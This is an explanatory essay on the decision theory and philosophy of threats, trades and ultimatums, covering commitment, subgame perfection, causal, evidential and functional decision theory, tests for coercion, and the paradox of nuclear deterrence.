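# Threats and trades in decision theory: can a policy of making threats be rational when others predict it?

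## What are threats, trades and ultimatums, and why does prediction matter?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Decision theory studies what a single agent ought to do, given what the agent believes and wants. Threats belong to both fields. A threat, as used here, is a plan to harm someone unless they comply, which the threatener would rather not carry out once the target has refused. A trade is a proposal that leaves the other person no worse off for declining than if nobody had proposed anything. In the ultimatum game, which resembles both, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or leaves both of them with nothing.

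A threatener usually loses something by carrying out a threat and gains nothing, because the target has already refused. A target who understands this may well refuse. Whether it can still be rational to threaten depends on whether one judges single acts or whole policies, and on how well each side can predict what the other will do.

### Three proposals in small numbers

In each of these examples, one person makes a proposal and another responds. Both get 0 if they never meet, and the other payoffs are gains or losses relative to that baseline. Philosophers disagree about how to choose the baseline, so they define threats differently.

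A woman is selling a bicycle that is worth $20 to her and $40 to a passer-by. She asks $30. If he accepts, each gains $10. If he declines, she keeps the bicycle and he keeps his money.

Now suppose a robber demands $10 and threatens to do $100 worth of harm if the target refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost him $5 in effort and risk. If the target pays, the robber gains $10 and the target loses $10. If the target refuses, the robber can either carry out the threat or walk away and leave both of them where they started.

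In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives two players $10 to divide. One player, the proposer, suggests a split in whole dollars, say $9 for herself and $1 for the responder. The responder can accept the $1 or refuse it, but if he refuses, both players get nothing.

With the proposer's payoff first, the three game trees end like this:

| Proposal | Recipient accepts | Recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|
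| Bicycle for $30 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robber's demand for $10 | 10, −10 | −5, −100 if the robber carries out the threat; 0, 0 if he walks away |
| $1 out of $10 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

The passer-by who declines the bicycle is as well off as he was before the offer. The robber's target would have preferred that the robber never approach him, since even paying leaves him at −10 and refusing may leave him at −100.

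The split of $10 looks much more like the sale. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article, uses the game to represent any bargain in which neither side can shop around. Its example is a used car worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. A sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of gains for the two to divide. A buyer who refuses to go above $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

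Suppose that doing the harm would earn the robber $5 instead of costing him $5. Then he would do it anyway if the target refused, and his words would be a warning rather than a threat. A warning states what the speaker would do in his own interest if the other person does not comply. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which shaped most later work on the subject. He used the word "threat" for both cases, but he separated a person who merely communicates his own incentives from one who threatens an act that he would have no incentive to perform.

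### Reasoning backward from the last move

Suppose that at each move, players consider only what can still happen and care only about the payoffs in the table. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting with the last move and working back to the first.

If the target refuses, the robber moves last. He gets −5 from carrying out the threat and 0 from walking away, so he walks away. The target can work this out, so he refuses, since paying would cost him 10 and he loses nothing by refusing. The robber can work out that the target will refuse, so he expects to get 0 from making the demand, the same as from staying at home. If making the demand lowers his payoff even slightly, he stays at home.

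In the ultimatum game the responder moves last. Faced with an offer of $1, she compares $1 with nothing and takes the dollar. The proposer foresees this and offers $1. If the rules allow an offer of $0, the responder has nothing to gain either way and might accept that too, so Collins, in *Sequential games*, finds two solutions, one with an offer of $1 and one with an offer of $0. (People in laboratories often turn low offers down.)

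Backward induction is stricter than the Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of one strategy for each player, where each strategy maximises that player's expected payoff given the strategies predicted for the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

The robbery has a Nash equilibrium in which the robber succeeds. The robber's strategy is to demand $10 and do the harm if the target refuses, and the target's strategy is to pay. The target does better to lose 10 than to lose 100, and the robber collects $10 without having to spend the $5, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the target would refuse, the robber would walk away from a refusal, and no money changes hands.

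The equilibrium in which the target pays depends on a plan that the robber would drop if he had to act on it. Osborne (2004), in the game theory textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes the same problem with a monopolist and a challenger who may enter the market. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the monopolist gets 2. If it enters and the monopolist acquiesces, the challenger gets 2 and the monopolist gets 1. If it enters and the monopolist fights, both get 0. "Stay out" paired with "fight any entrant" is a Nash equilibrium, but only because the monopolist never has to fight. Once the challenger has entered, the monopolist does better by acquiescing, since it gets 1 instead of 0.

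Subgame perfection removes equilibria of this sort. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if each player's strategy is a best reply to the others after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that the strategies rule out. The encyclopedia entry *Subgame Perfection* credits the 1965 definition to the economist Reinhard Selten. The definition helps make precise the common complaint that a threat is not credible. A threat is credible if the target has reason to believe the threatener will carry it out. When players are forward-looking and cannot bind themselves in advance, a plan that fails subgame perfection gives the target no such reason.

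The responder's plan in the ultimatum game can fail this test too. Suppose she plans to refuse anything below $5, and the proposer therefore offers $5. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect, because if the proposer offered $1 instead, she would lose a dollar by refusing. By this standard, her plan to punish a bad offer is no more credible than the robber's plan to punish a refusal.

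### Binding oneself in advance

All of this assumes that players cannot commit themselves. A commitment is anything that guarantees an agent will later act in a stated way, whatever it then prefers. Osborne points out that if the monopolist could commit to fighting, the challenger would stay out, and the monopolist would benefit from having given up its freedom to back down.

Schelling built his essay on this idea, which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will not go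 above $16,000 is now true, and he only has to show the seller the contract. The seller's best hope is to find the third party and pay them to release the buyer from the bet.

The robber can use the same trick. Before making his demand, he gives $20 to an accomplice, who will keep it if the target refuses and the robber walks away. Walking away would then cost the robber $20 and carrying out the threat would cost him $5, so he would carry it out. A target who knows about the arrangement pays the $10, and the robber gets his $20 back without spending the $5. As Schelling puts it, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end", and harm becomes less likely the more certain it is to follow a refusal.

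Less formal methods can have the same effect. Schelling imagines a man who knocks on a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because a person who seems not to care about the consequences doesn't need a contract to be believed. Another method is to spend the money needed to carry out a threat in advance. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates this with nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits that a plaintiff brings in the hope of a settlement. If the robber had already spent his $5 before knocking, doing the harm would cost him nothing more, and a little spite would be enough to make him do it.

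Targets can bind themselves as well. According to Schelling, a target who is visibly obstinate, unable to understand the threat, or impossible to reach may deter it. But the target must show obstinacy before the threatener commits, because afterwards it only guarantees that both sides lose.

Myerson traces much of modern game theory to these observations. In the 1950s most theorists worked with cooperative models, which record only how much each group of players could secure together and leave out the order of moves. In 1964 Selten noted that such models assumed away the problem of commitment, and he cited Schelling as having raised it. Selten's work on subgame perfection followed a year later.

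### Acts, policies and predictors

A bond or a bet changes what the agent will later want to do, and prediction can have a similar effect without any such device. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it may meet. A predictor is an agent that forecasts another's policy, perfectly or imperfectly, and acts on the forecast. A strategy, as Osborne defines it, already has the form of a policy, since it specifies a move even for situations that never come up. A predictor can respond to those moves even though the agent never makes them.

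Suppose a robber always carries out his threat when a target refuses, and cannot tell one stranger from another. If a share *q* of his targets give in, he earns an average of 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) dollars per target, which is positive when *q* is more than one third. If half give in, he averages $2.50 per target. Each person who refuses suffers a loss of 100.

Now suppose that he can read his targets' policies before he approaches them. He demands money only from those who would pay and leaves the others alone. Refusing was a terrible policy when he was guessing, but now those who would refuse lose nothing. Each policy still prescribes the same acts, and the only change is in who receives a demand.

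So an agent may benefit from a policy that includes acts it would regret, but three theories of rational choice differ on whether the acts themselves are rational.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. The agent holds fixed everything the act cannot influence, including any prediction already made.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It judges each act by what is probably true given that it takes that act, including things the act doesn't cause.

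Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The wider family of theories built on this idea is called logical decision theory.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box's contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. It takes both and usually finds the opaque box empty. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box because the expected payoff is $990,000 given that choice and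 $11,000 given that it takes both. An FDT agent also takes only the opaque box, but it does so because the prediction depends on the same decision procedure it is now running. It therefore doesn't treat the prediction as fixed when it compares its options.

Defenders of CDT know that people who take one box end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes one response. Before the predictor looks, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes, so a rational policy can include an irrational act. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had.

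A case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit separates FDT from EDT, which Newcomb's problem does not. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy finds an agent dying in the desert, and will take her to town only if the driver expects her to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once the agent is safely in town, paying neither causes anything good nor gives evidence of anything good, so CDT and EDT agents would both keep the money. The driver can tell, and leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the ride.

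A robber's target is in a similar position once the robber has made his demand. If the robber is sure to carry out his threat, CDT and EDT agents both pay, because paying yields −10 and refusing yields −100. An FDT agent facing a good enough predictor refuses, because a robber who foresaw the refusal would not have come.

The trouble is that the robber can reason in the same way. Leave out the robber who makes empty threats, and the choice of policies looks like this, again with the robber's payoff first:

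| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Robber threatens and always carries it out | 10, −10 | −5, −100 |
| Robber never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The target does better to pay if they predict that the robber will choose the top row, and the robber does better to stay at home if they predict that the target will choose the right-hand column. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and each favors the party whose policy the other treats as fixed.

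The ultimatum game has the same problem. According to Arbital, a CDT proposer who can simulate a responder that rejects everything below $9 will offer $9, while a CDT responder will accept $1 from a proposer who can simulate her. When both sides reason about each other's policies, the result is what the article calls "precommitment warfare", with no obvious way for either to commit first. Its author knew of no formal solution, but the article sketches an informal one in which the responder refuses low offers only some of the time. Prediction can make both the robber's threat and the target's refusal credible, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two should give way.

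## What makes a proposal a threat and not a trade?

If a reputation for refusing threats can keep them away, it may seem sensible to refuse every threat and judge every trade on its merits. That policy requires a way to tell threats from trades. A robber's demand is clearly a threat, and a woman's offer to sell her bicycle is clearly a trade. It is harder to classify a union's warning that it will strike unless wages go up, or a stranger's demand for $1,000 before he will pull a child out of a river.

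People who write about threats use four tests. Each takes the form of a question, and a yes points to a threat:

- Baseline test: is the recipient worse off for declining than if nobody had made the proposal?
- Cost test: if the recipient declines, does the proposer lose by doing what he said he would do?
- Predictability test: would the recipient do better if the proposer knew in advance that the recipient never responds to such proposals?
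- Origin test: does the proposer plan to do harm, or to withhold something, only because he expects a response?

### Worse off than what?

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) provided the framework for the baseline test. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), the vast majority of later accounts follow Nozick in treating coercion as one person using threats to pressure another's will. For Nozick, roughly, one person coerces another only if he makes a credible threat and the other gives in, at least partly to avoid the threatened harm. On this account, a robber whose target refuses has made a threat but hasn't coerced anyone.

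Nozick decided whether a proposal is a threat by comparing it with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion compares what would happen if the recipient complied with what would happen if he didn't, and takes the outcome he likes less. If that outcome is worse for him than the normal course of events, the proposal is a threat. A robber proposes to harm people if they keep their wallets. People who keep their wallets normally go unharmed, so his proposal is a threat. If a customer declines to pay a travel agent for a holiday, he doesn't get the holiday, which is what normally happens, so the agent's proposal is an offer.

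The philosopher Hillel Steiner put the idea into symbols in 1975, in a version that *Coercive Offers* reports and criticises. Let *a* be how good complying is for the recipient, *b* how good declining is, and *n* how good things would have been without the proposal. Steiner then has three categories:

- offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- "throffer", a mixture of threat and offer: *a* > *n* > *b*

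For the passer-by who can buy a bicycle, *a* is 10 while *b* and *n* are both 0. For the robber's target, *a* is −10, *b* is −100 and *n* is 0. A gangster makes a throffer if he offers a shopkeeper $50 to hide stolen goods and threatens to smash her window if she declines.

*Coercive Offers* objects that a proposal can be an offer even when the recipient would do better to decline. Suppose the seller asks $50 for a bicycle that is worth $40 to the passer-by. The passer-by would end up at −10 if he accepted and at 0 if he declined, so the proposal doesn't meet Steiner's definition of an offer, although it is plainly still an offer, if a bad one. The relevant comparison is between *b* and *n*, and *n* is hard to determine.

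In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with what the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes two baselines for judging this proposal. The statistical baseline is what normally happens, and by that standard the proposal is an offer, because the slave loses nothing by declining. The moral baseline is what morality requires, and by that standard the proposal is a threat, because the owner ought not to beat the slave or own him.

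When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather live in a world without beatings, so the owner is threatening him. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines differ, and proposed that they always count. The Stanford entry replies with the case of an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay. Customers would prefer free electricity, so if their preferences set the baseline, this ordinary policy would count as a threat.

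Other philosophers each used a single baseline. Alan Wertheimer used a moral one, under which a proposer makes a threat if he says he will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. David Zimmerman wanted to leave morality out, so he compared the proposal with what the recipient could have had without the proposer's interference. In his example, an employer offers a destitute man on an island a job for a pittance and prevents him from building a boat. The job is better than starving but worse than what the man could find on the mainland, so Zimmerman called the offer coercive.

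Harry Frankfurt thought the expected course of events was the wrong baseline for telling threats from offers. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his work, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. The same problem affects one of Nozick's own cases, in which a drug dealer refuses to sell to a regular customer, an addict, unless the addict beats somebody up. Nozick held that the dealer was threatening to withhold the drugs, because the addict could normally buy them for money. Another handout from the course, on Nozick's essay and also called *Coercion* (2026), objects that the dealer may only have changed his terms, as a baker does when he raises the price of bread.

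Frankfurt instead proposed comparing the recipient's situation with what it would have been had the proposer never intervened. If the recipient is worse off, the proposal is a threat. This resolves the merchant's case, but it also seems to turn the dealer's demand into an offer. So Frankfurt added that withholding a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power. That requires that the recipient cannot readily get the benefit elsewhere and needs it to avoid a serious decline in his welfare, and that the proposer demands an unfair price. Deciding whether a price is unfair requires the kind of moral judgment that the original comparison seemed to avoid.

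### What the harm costs the threatener

The cost test needs no baseline for the recipient. It follows Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, which he illustrated with a trespasser. A landowner gives a warning if he says he will call the police, but makes a threat if he says he will shoot. A warning can benefit both sides, since the trespasser learns something true and can leave before the police come. *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* (Klein and O'Flaherty, 1993) later built on Schelling's work.

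Schelling also separated threats from ordinary commitments. A house buyer who bets that he won't pay more than $16,000 fixes his action in advance. A threatener commits to a response to what the other side does, so he needs the other side to move first, or at least to promise how it will move.

The game theorists Luce and Raiffa characterised threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". Schelling rejected this condition. If a robber demands $10 and threatens to make the target lose $100, a target who believes him will pay whether carrying out the threat would cost the robber $5 or $500, because the target only has to compare losing $10 with losing $100. The robber's cost does affect whether the target believes him.

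Nozick drew the line between threats and warnings by motive, and this gives slightly different results. The handout on his essay describes four employers, each of whom announces that he will close the business if his workers vote for a union:

| Employer | By motive | By the cost test |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather stay open, and commits himself to closing in order to deter the vote | Threat | Threat |
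| Doesn't care whether he closes, and makes the announcement to deter the vote | Threat | No cost, so no threat |
| Would really rather close, and says so in order to deter the vote | Disputed | Warning |
| Would really rather close, and says so only to inform the workers | Warning | Warning |

The third employer is like a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. She tells him because she wants to change his behaviour, but she would fail him for bad work anyway. Nozick's intuition was that she is giving a warning. The employer who doesn't care either way is a problem for the cost test, because closing costs him nothing, yet he plans to close only because the prospect will frighten his workers.

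It is often hard to tell what a speaker would prefer. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* describes four friends who vote on which film to see. The one who loses the vote says that he is going home. If he has just remembered that he left the oven on, this is an announcement, and his friends can do nothing about it. If he would stay for a different film, it is a threat, which neither he nor his friends want him to carry out. Because he hasn't said why he is leaving, he can later deny making a threat and say it was because of the oven.

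A more serious problem is that people can gain by doing terrible harm. Suppose the robber has let his target see his face. If he walks away after a refusal, he expects the police to catch him, which would be as bad for him as losing $20. Hurting the target still costs $5 but keeps the target quiet. He now prefers to hurt the target, so by the cost test he is only giving a warning. Yet the target would have been safe if the robber had never come, and the robber would have stayed home if he had expected a refusal.

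A demand can be more effective when the person making it would benefit from doing the harm. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) studied threateners who cannot commit to doing the harm after a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If doing the harm would leave the threatener worse off, he cannot extract any money. If he would benefit from it, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat after the target pays.

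### A tree for extortion

A small game tree includes both the baseline and the loss to the extorter. The extorter moves first, and either lets a default outcome happen or makes a threat. After a threat, the target surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down.

With the robber's payoff first, the original robbery gives 0, 0 for the default, 10, −10 for surrender, −5, −100 if he carries out the threat, and 0, 0 if he backs down. It meets four conditions:

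1. Surrender is the extorter's best outcome. Otherwise he would have no reason to make the threat.
2. Surrender is worse for the target than the default.
3. Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and also worse than the default.
4. Carrying out the threat is worse for the target than the default.

The fourth condition is meant to separate extortion from ordinary negotiation. Negotiators also threaten each other in a loose sense, since every offer implies that the person making it may walk away. When the fourth condition holds, the target would have preferred an extorter who couldn't make any credible threats.

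The third condition contains two comparisons, which give different results for the robber who has shown his face. He would rather do the harm than back down, but he would rather have stayed at home than do the harm. Schelling's definition covers only the comparison with backing down.

All four conditions depend on the default, even the first, which requires surrender to be better for the extorter than the default. Changing the default can therefore turn a trade into extortion. In the bicycle example, the bicycle is worth $20 to the seller and $40 to the passer-by. If the default is that they never meet, her price of $30 leaves him $10 better off, so the second condition fails. But if he had expected to pay $25 and we treat a sale at that price as the default, the default gives her $5 and him $15. She asks for $30 and says she will otherwise keep the bicycle. If he surrenders, each gets $10,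 which is her best outcome but worse for him than the default. If she keeps the bicycle, both get 0, which is worse for her than backing down and selling for $25, and worse for him than the default. All four conditions now hold, although the bicycle, the $30 price and their preferences are the same as before.

Changing the starting point can also make a threat look like a trade. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to her. She will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If the starting point is the outcome in which she presses the button, the payment leaves her $1,500 better off and him $9,000 better off, just like a sale that creates $10,500 of gains. The article concludes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, and that something other than this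 structure must distinguish them.

People in real disputes argue about the default for this reason. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials treated a Cuba without Soviet missiles as the default. Soviet officials could answer that the United States had stationed missiles in Turkey, so a country could evidently place them on an ally's territory. When managers want to cut wages in a declining industry, the union treats the old wage as the default, while the managers treat a profitable company as the default. Even the absence of a deal can be a strange choice of default. If one traveller has all the water and another has all the food, both will die without a trade, but neither would let that happen.

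*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that one possible default is what each person would do if they were simply maximising their own utility. This gives an odd result for laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A complete egoist wouldn't help, so by this standard the law extorts help from him. The article notes that one could also describe such laws as a trade, since the average person benefits from living under them.

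### What if the proposer expected no response?

One way around the dispute is to replace the default with what the proposer would have done if he hadn't thought that a threat or a trade could work. This leads to the predictability test. The target of extortion is better off if people know that he won't respond to it, while someone who wants to trade is better off if people know that he will.

The robber who can read policies leaves known refusers alone. A seller who can read policies also doesn't approach someone who never buys bicycles, but that person misses a gain of $10. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how giving in to extortion encourages other people to try it, whereas a successful bargain encourages them to offer more trades.

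The predictability test fails when the proposer ignores what he knows about how the target will respond. Suppose a robber threatens everybody and always carries out his threat, even against people he knows will refuse. If a target known to refuse loses 100 and one known to pay loses 10, the target does better to be known as someone who pays, so the test classifies this robber as a trader.

Under the origin test, a robber's demand is a threat if he adopted his policy for the money, since he would never have become a robber had he expected nobody to pay. The test must be applied to what he plans to do after a refusal, because people also make ordinary offers in the hope of a response. A woman selling a bicycle wouldn't advertise it if she expected no buyers, but she would still keep it. She isn't keeping it to get a response, so her offer is a trade.

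Some ordinary businesses also fail the origin test. Imagine a railway that fits hard benches in its third-class carriages, though soft ones would cost no more, so that passengers who can afford it will buy second-class tickets. The railway makes third class uncomfortable only because it expects passengers to respond, and all the passengers would be better off if it knew that they wouldn't. Many people resent this kind of pricing. But a third-class passenger still gets a journey that he prefers to staying at home, and few would say that the railway has extorted money from the passengers in second class.

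A robber who hurts people for pleasure creates the opposite difficulty. He would attack his target even if he expected no money, so the target may be glad of the chance to pay him $10 to stop. His offer is a threat by the moral baseline, but not by the origin, cost or predictability tests, or by the baseline of what the target could expect.

This gives extorters a reason to acquire a taste for cruelty, or to pretend to have one. Arguably, a robber who cultivated the taste because it made people pay is still threatening them, since he planned around their response. But it isn't clear how far back into the origins of a taste we should look. Human anger may have evolved because it made other people give in, and that wouldn't make every angry person an extorter.

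### Five cases

The answers depend on details that short descriptions leave out, so the cases need some numbers.

The seller asks $30 for the bicycle and already has an offer of $29 from someone else, so she would rather turn the passer-by away than accept $25 from him. The robber, as in the original example, can read his targets' policies and loses $5 if he carries out his threat.

The lender's borrower has stopped repaying a loan of $200,000. The lender would recover $190,000 by repossessing and selling the house, and expects only $150,000 if it waits. The rescuer is a stranger who finds a child drowning and a parent on the bank who cannot swim. He asks for $1,000 to save the child, and would walk on if he expected no money. Each striker produces $300 worth of goods a day and earns $200. The strikers want $220 a day, have no better job to go to, and have a contract that allows them to strike.

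| Case | Worse off for declining than expected? | Worse off than morality requires? | Does carrying it out cost the proposer? | Better to be known to refuse? | Planned only for the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | No | No | No | No | No |
| Armed robbery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lender | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rescuer | No | Yes, if he has a duty to help | No | No | No |
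| Strike | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sale, the robbery and the lender's demand each get the same classification under every test. The lender's demand is a warning, because the lender will repossess the house in its own interest. The classification of the rescuer's and the strikers' proposals depends on whether the baseline is moral.

A rescuer who demands payment is a problem for anyone who wants to distinguish threats from trades without appealing to morality. If he is refused, he walks on, just as he would have done if payment had been impossible. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, discusses a rescuer who charges a drowning man $10,000. His proposal is an offer by the statistical test, since the man would otherwise die, but a threat by the moral test if he has a duty to rescue the man. Wertheimer also described a phenomenological test, which depends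 on how the recipient sees the proposal.

We can use the moral baseline to settle the case only if we already know what strangers owe each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that refusing an easy rescue may not violate anyone's rights. If it doesn't, and rights set the baseline, then even demanding an exorbitant price for the rescue is not a threat.

The rescuer becomes a threatener by every test in the table if he would have jumped in for free had he thought the parent had no money. He then withholds his help only because he expects to sell it, and the parent would do better with a reputation for never paying. Frankfurt's subtraction still gives a different answer, because the child would have drowned if the rescuer had never come. So a rescuer who makes no proposal and a rescuer who stays away are different baselines, though in a robbery the two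 are equivalent.

The moral baseline is the only one of the five that doesn't point to the strike being a threat. Without the demand, the workers would have kept working for $200 a day. Striking costs each of them that wage, and they plan to strike only because the owner may give in. If they knew that he never would, they would stay at work, and he would keep $100 a day per worker instead of the $80 left after a raise. But by the moral baseline, the strike leaves the owner no worse off than he ought to be, because the workers have a right to stop work. If they could earn $210 elsewhere and were ready to leave, their demand would be a warning.

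If house prices fall, the lender is in the same position as the strikers. Suppose a forced sale would now bring in only $120,000. Repossession would cost the lender $30,000 compared with waiting, so a borrower who was known never to give in could keep the house. Most people would still hesitate to call the lender an extorter, because the borrower agreed to these terms. The result of the predictability test also depends on when it is applied. Once the borrower has the money, he gains from a reputation for not responding, but he would never have got the loan with that reputation.

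Blackmail shows that the moral baseline isn't enough either. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report another person's crime to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, and it doesn't leave the criminal worse off than he is entitled to be. If the blackmailer would rather not take the trouble to report it, all five answers are the same as for the strike, yet many people condemn blackmail and accept strikes. Some philosophers add that a legitimate act becomes illegitimate pressure when it has no proper connection with the demand. On this view, the blackmail is illegitimate because a police report has nothing to do with a clinical trial, while a strike is properly connected with a demand for higher wages.

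The predictability test is the most directly relevant one for someone choosing a policy, since it concerns the effects of a reputation for refusing. But in a wage dispute it applies to both sides. The owner would rather pay $220 than lose his workers, so they would do better if he knew that they never work for $200. By this test his offer of $200 is a threat to them, just as their strike is a threat to him. The same thing happens whenever two people have a gain to divide and either can walk away, which is why a plan to refuse an unfair split in the ultimatum game is so hard to classify.

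## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

A robber who cares only about what happens from now on will walk away once his target has refused to pay. But he may have had a good reason to become someone who carries out his threats. Philosophers, most of them thinking about nuclear weapons, have disagreed since the 1970s about whether that reason also justifies carrying out a threat that has failed.

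### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders can't bluff, because leaks or spies would probably give them away. If they really intend to retaliate, the enemy very likely won't attack. But if the enemy attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

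Kavka called this a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one if she correctly and reasonably believes four things:

- She probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent a very harmful and unjust act.
- The intention would very likely prevent that act.
- Both harms are very large, and the one she threatens is about as large as the one she wants to prevent, or smaller.
- If the act happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out her threat.

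He expected few real situations to meet all four conditions, since people can usually hope to get away with a bluff.

Kavka argued that in such a situation it is right for the leaders to intend to retaliate, even though it would be wrong to retaliate. Most people believe that it is wrong to intend to do something you know is wrong. Kavka thought this seems obvious because an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the leaders never retaliate.

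But a leader who is both rational and good can't form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. She can pledge to do it, but Kavka denied that this would give her a rational intention. He concluded that it would be right for her to try to corrupt herself, perhaps through a re-education programme that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Strategists had already discussed handing control of the weapons to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka pointed out that the vengeful person could be the leader's own future self.

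### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

Kavka wrote mainly about morality, but the problem also arises for someone who only wants to achieve her own aims. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a leader who wants as little harm as possible to everyone, including the enemy. She most wants to avoid an attack, but if one comes, she would rather not retaliate, since that would only add to the harm.

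Suppose a defender assigns a value of 0 to no attack, −100 to an attack without retaliation, and −180 to an attack followed by retaliation. The enemy will certainly attack unless she intends to retaliate, in which case the chance of an attack falls to 5%. Her expected value is therefore −9 if she intends to retaliate and −100 if she doesn't.

David Gauthier defended retaliation in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that it is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises expected utility, and that it is then rational to act on it. On this view, if the enemy attacks anyway, the leader can rationally retaliate, although this lowers her utility from −100 to −180. Gauthier thought that a person who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires.

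The philosopher David Lewis (1984) rejected this step in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. He replied that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are two acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. On his view, the leader should form the intention but should not act on it if deterrence fails. Having formed the intention, however, may cause her to retaliate even though she shouldn't.

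Lewis stressed that the paradox doesn't arise in every case of deterrence. A leader might have an ordinary reason to retaliate if it would achieve something, such as preserving a reputation she had staked on it. If a bluff would work, she wouldn't need to intend to retaliate. He thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised.

According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kavka and Lewis thought that whether one may make a threat is logically independent of whether one may carry it out. Dworkin sided with Gauthier, holding that a legitimate threat needs no separate justification when the time comes to carry it out.

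Lewis's position is consistent, but if the leader agrees with him that retaliation would be irrational, and knows that she is rational, she has no obvious way to intend it. Gauthier wanted a theory on which she could intend to retaliate simply by deciding to.

### The harvest and the toxin

Ten years later, Gauthier still thought a rational person could bind herself by making up her mind, but he no longer thought this worked for threats in general. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so she won't need her neighbour's help or good opinion again, and she doesn't care about his welfare.

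Suppose each farmer gains 5 from being helped and loses 2 by helping. Each gets 3 if they help each other and 0 if they both work alone. But once her neighbour has helped her, the farmer can keep the whole 5 by leaving for Florida instead of helping him. He is good at judging sincerity and she is a poor liar, so he can tell that she would leave. He therefore doesn't help her, and both get 0.

The farmer needs to give him a sincere assurance. Gauthier used "assurance" for something stronger than a statement of intention but weaker than a moral promise. She may later break the assurance, but she can't choose now to give it and break it, because giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it. The best course of action she can choose as a whole is therefore to give the assurance and keep it, which earns her 3.

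Gauthier considered the objection that the farmer's reasons might change. Before the harvest, the value of the whole plan would count for more, and after it, she would have more reason to save herself the work. Gauthier answered that the farmer can foresee this change, and if she knows that her reason for helping will be too weak when the time comes, she can't sincerely say now that she will help.

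One might also object that the farmer has done as well as a rational person can, and that someone with a stronger conscience just has an advantage. Gauthier didn't accept this. Being rational means choosing well among the acts open to a person, so he found it troubling that a rational person should do worse by her own standards than she could have.

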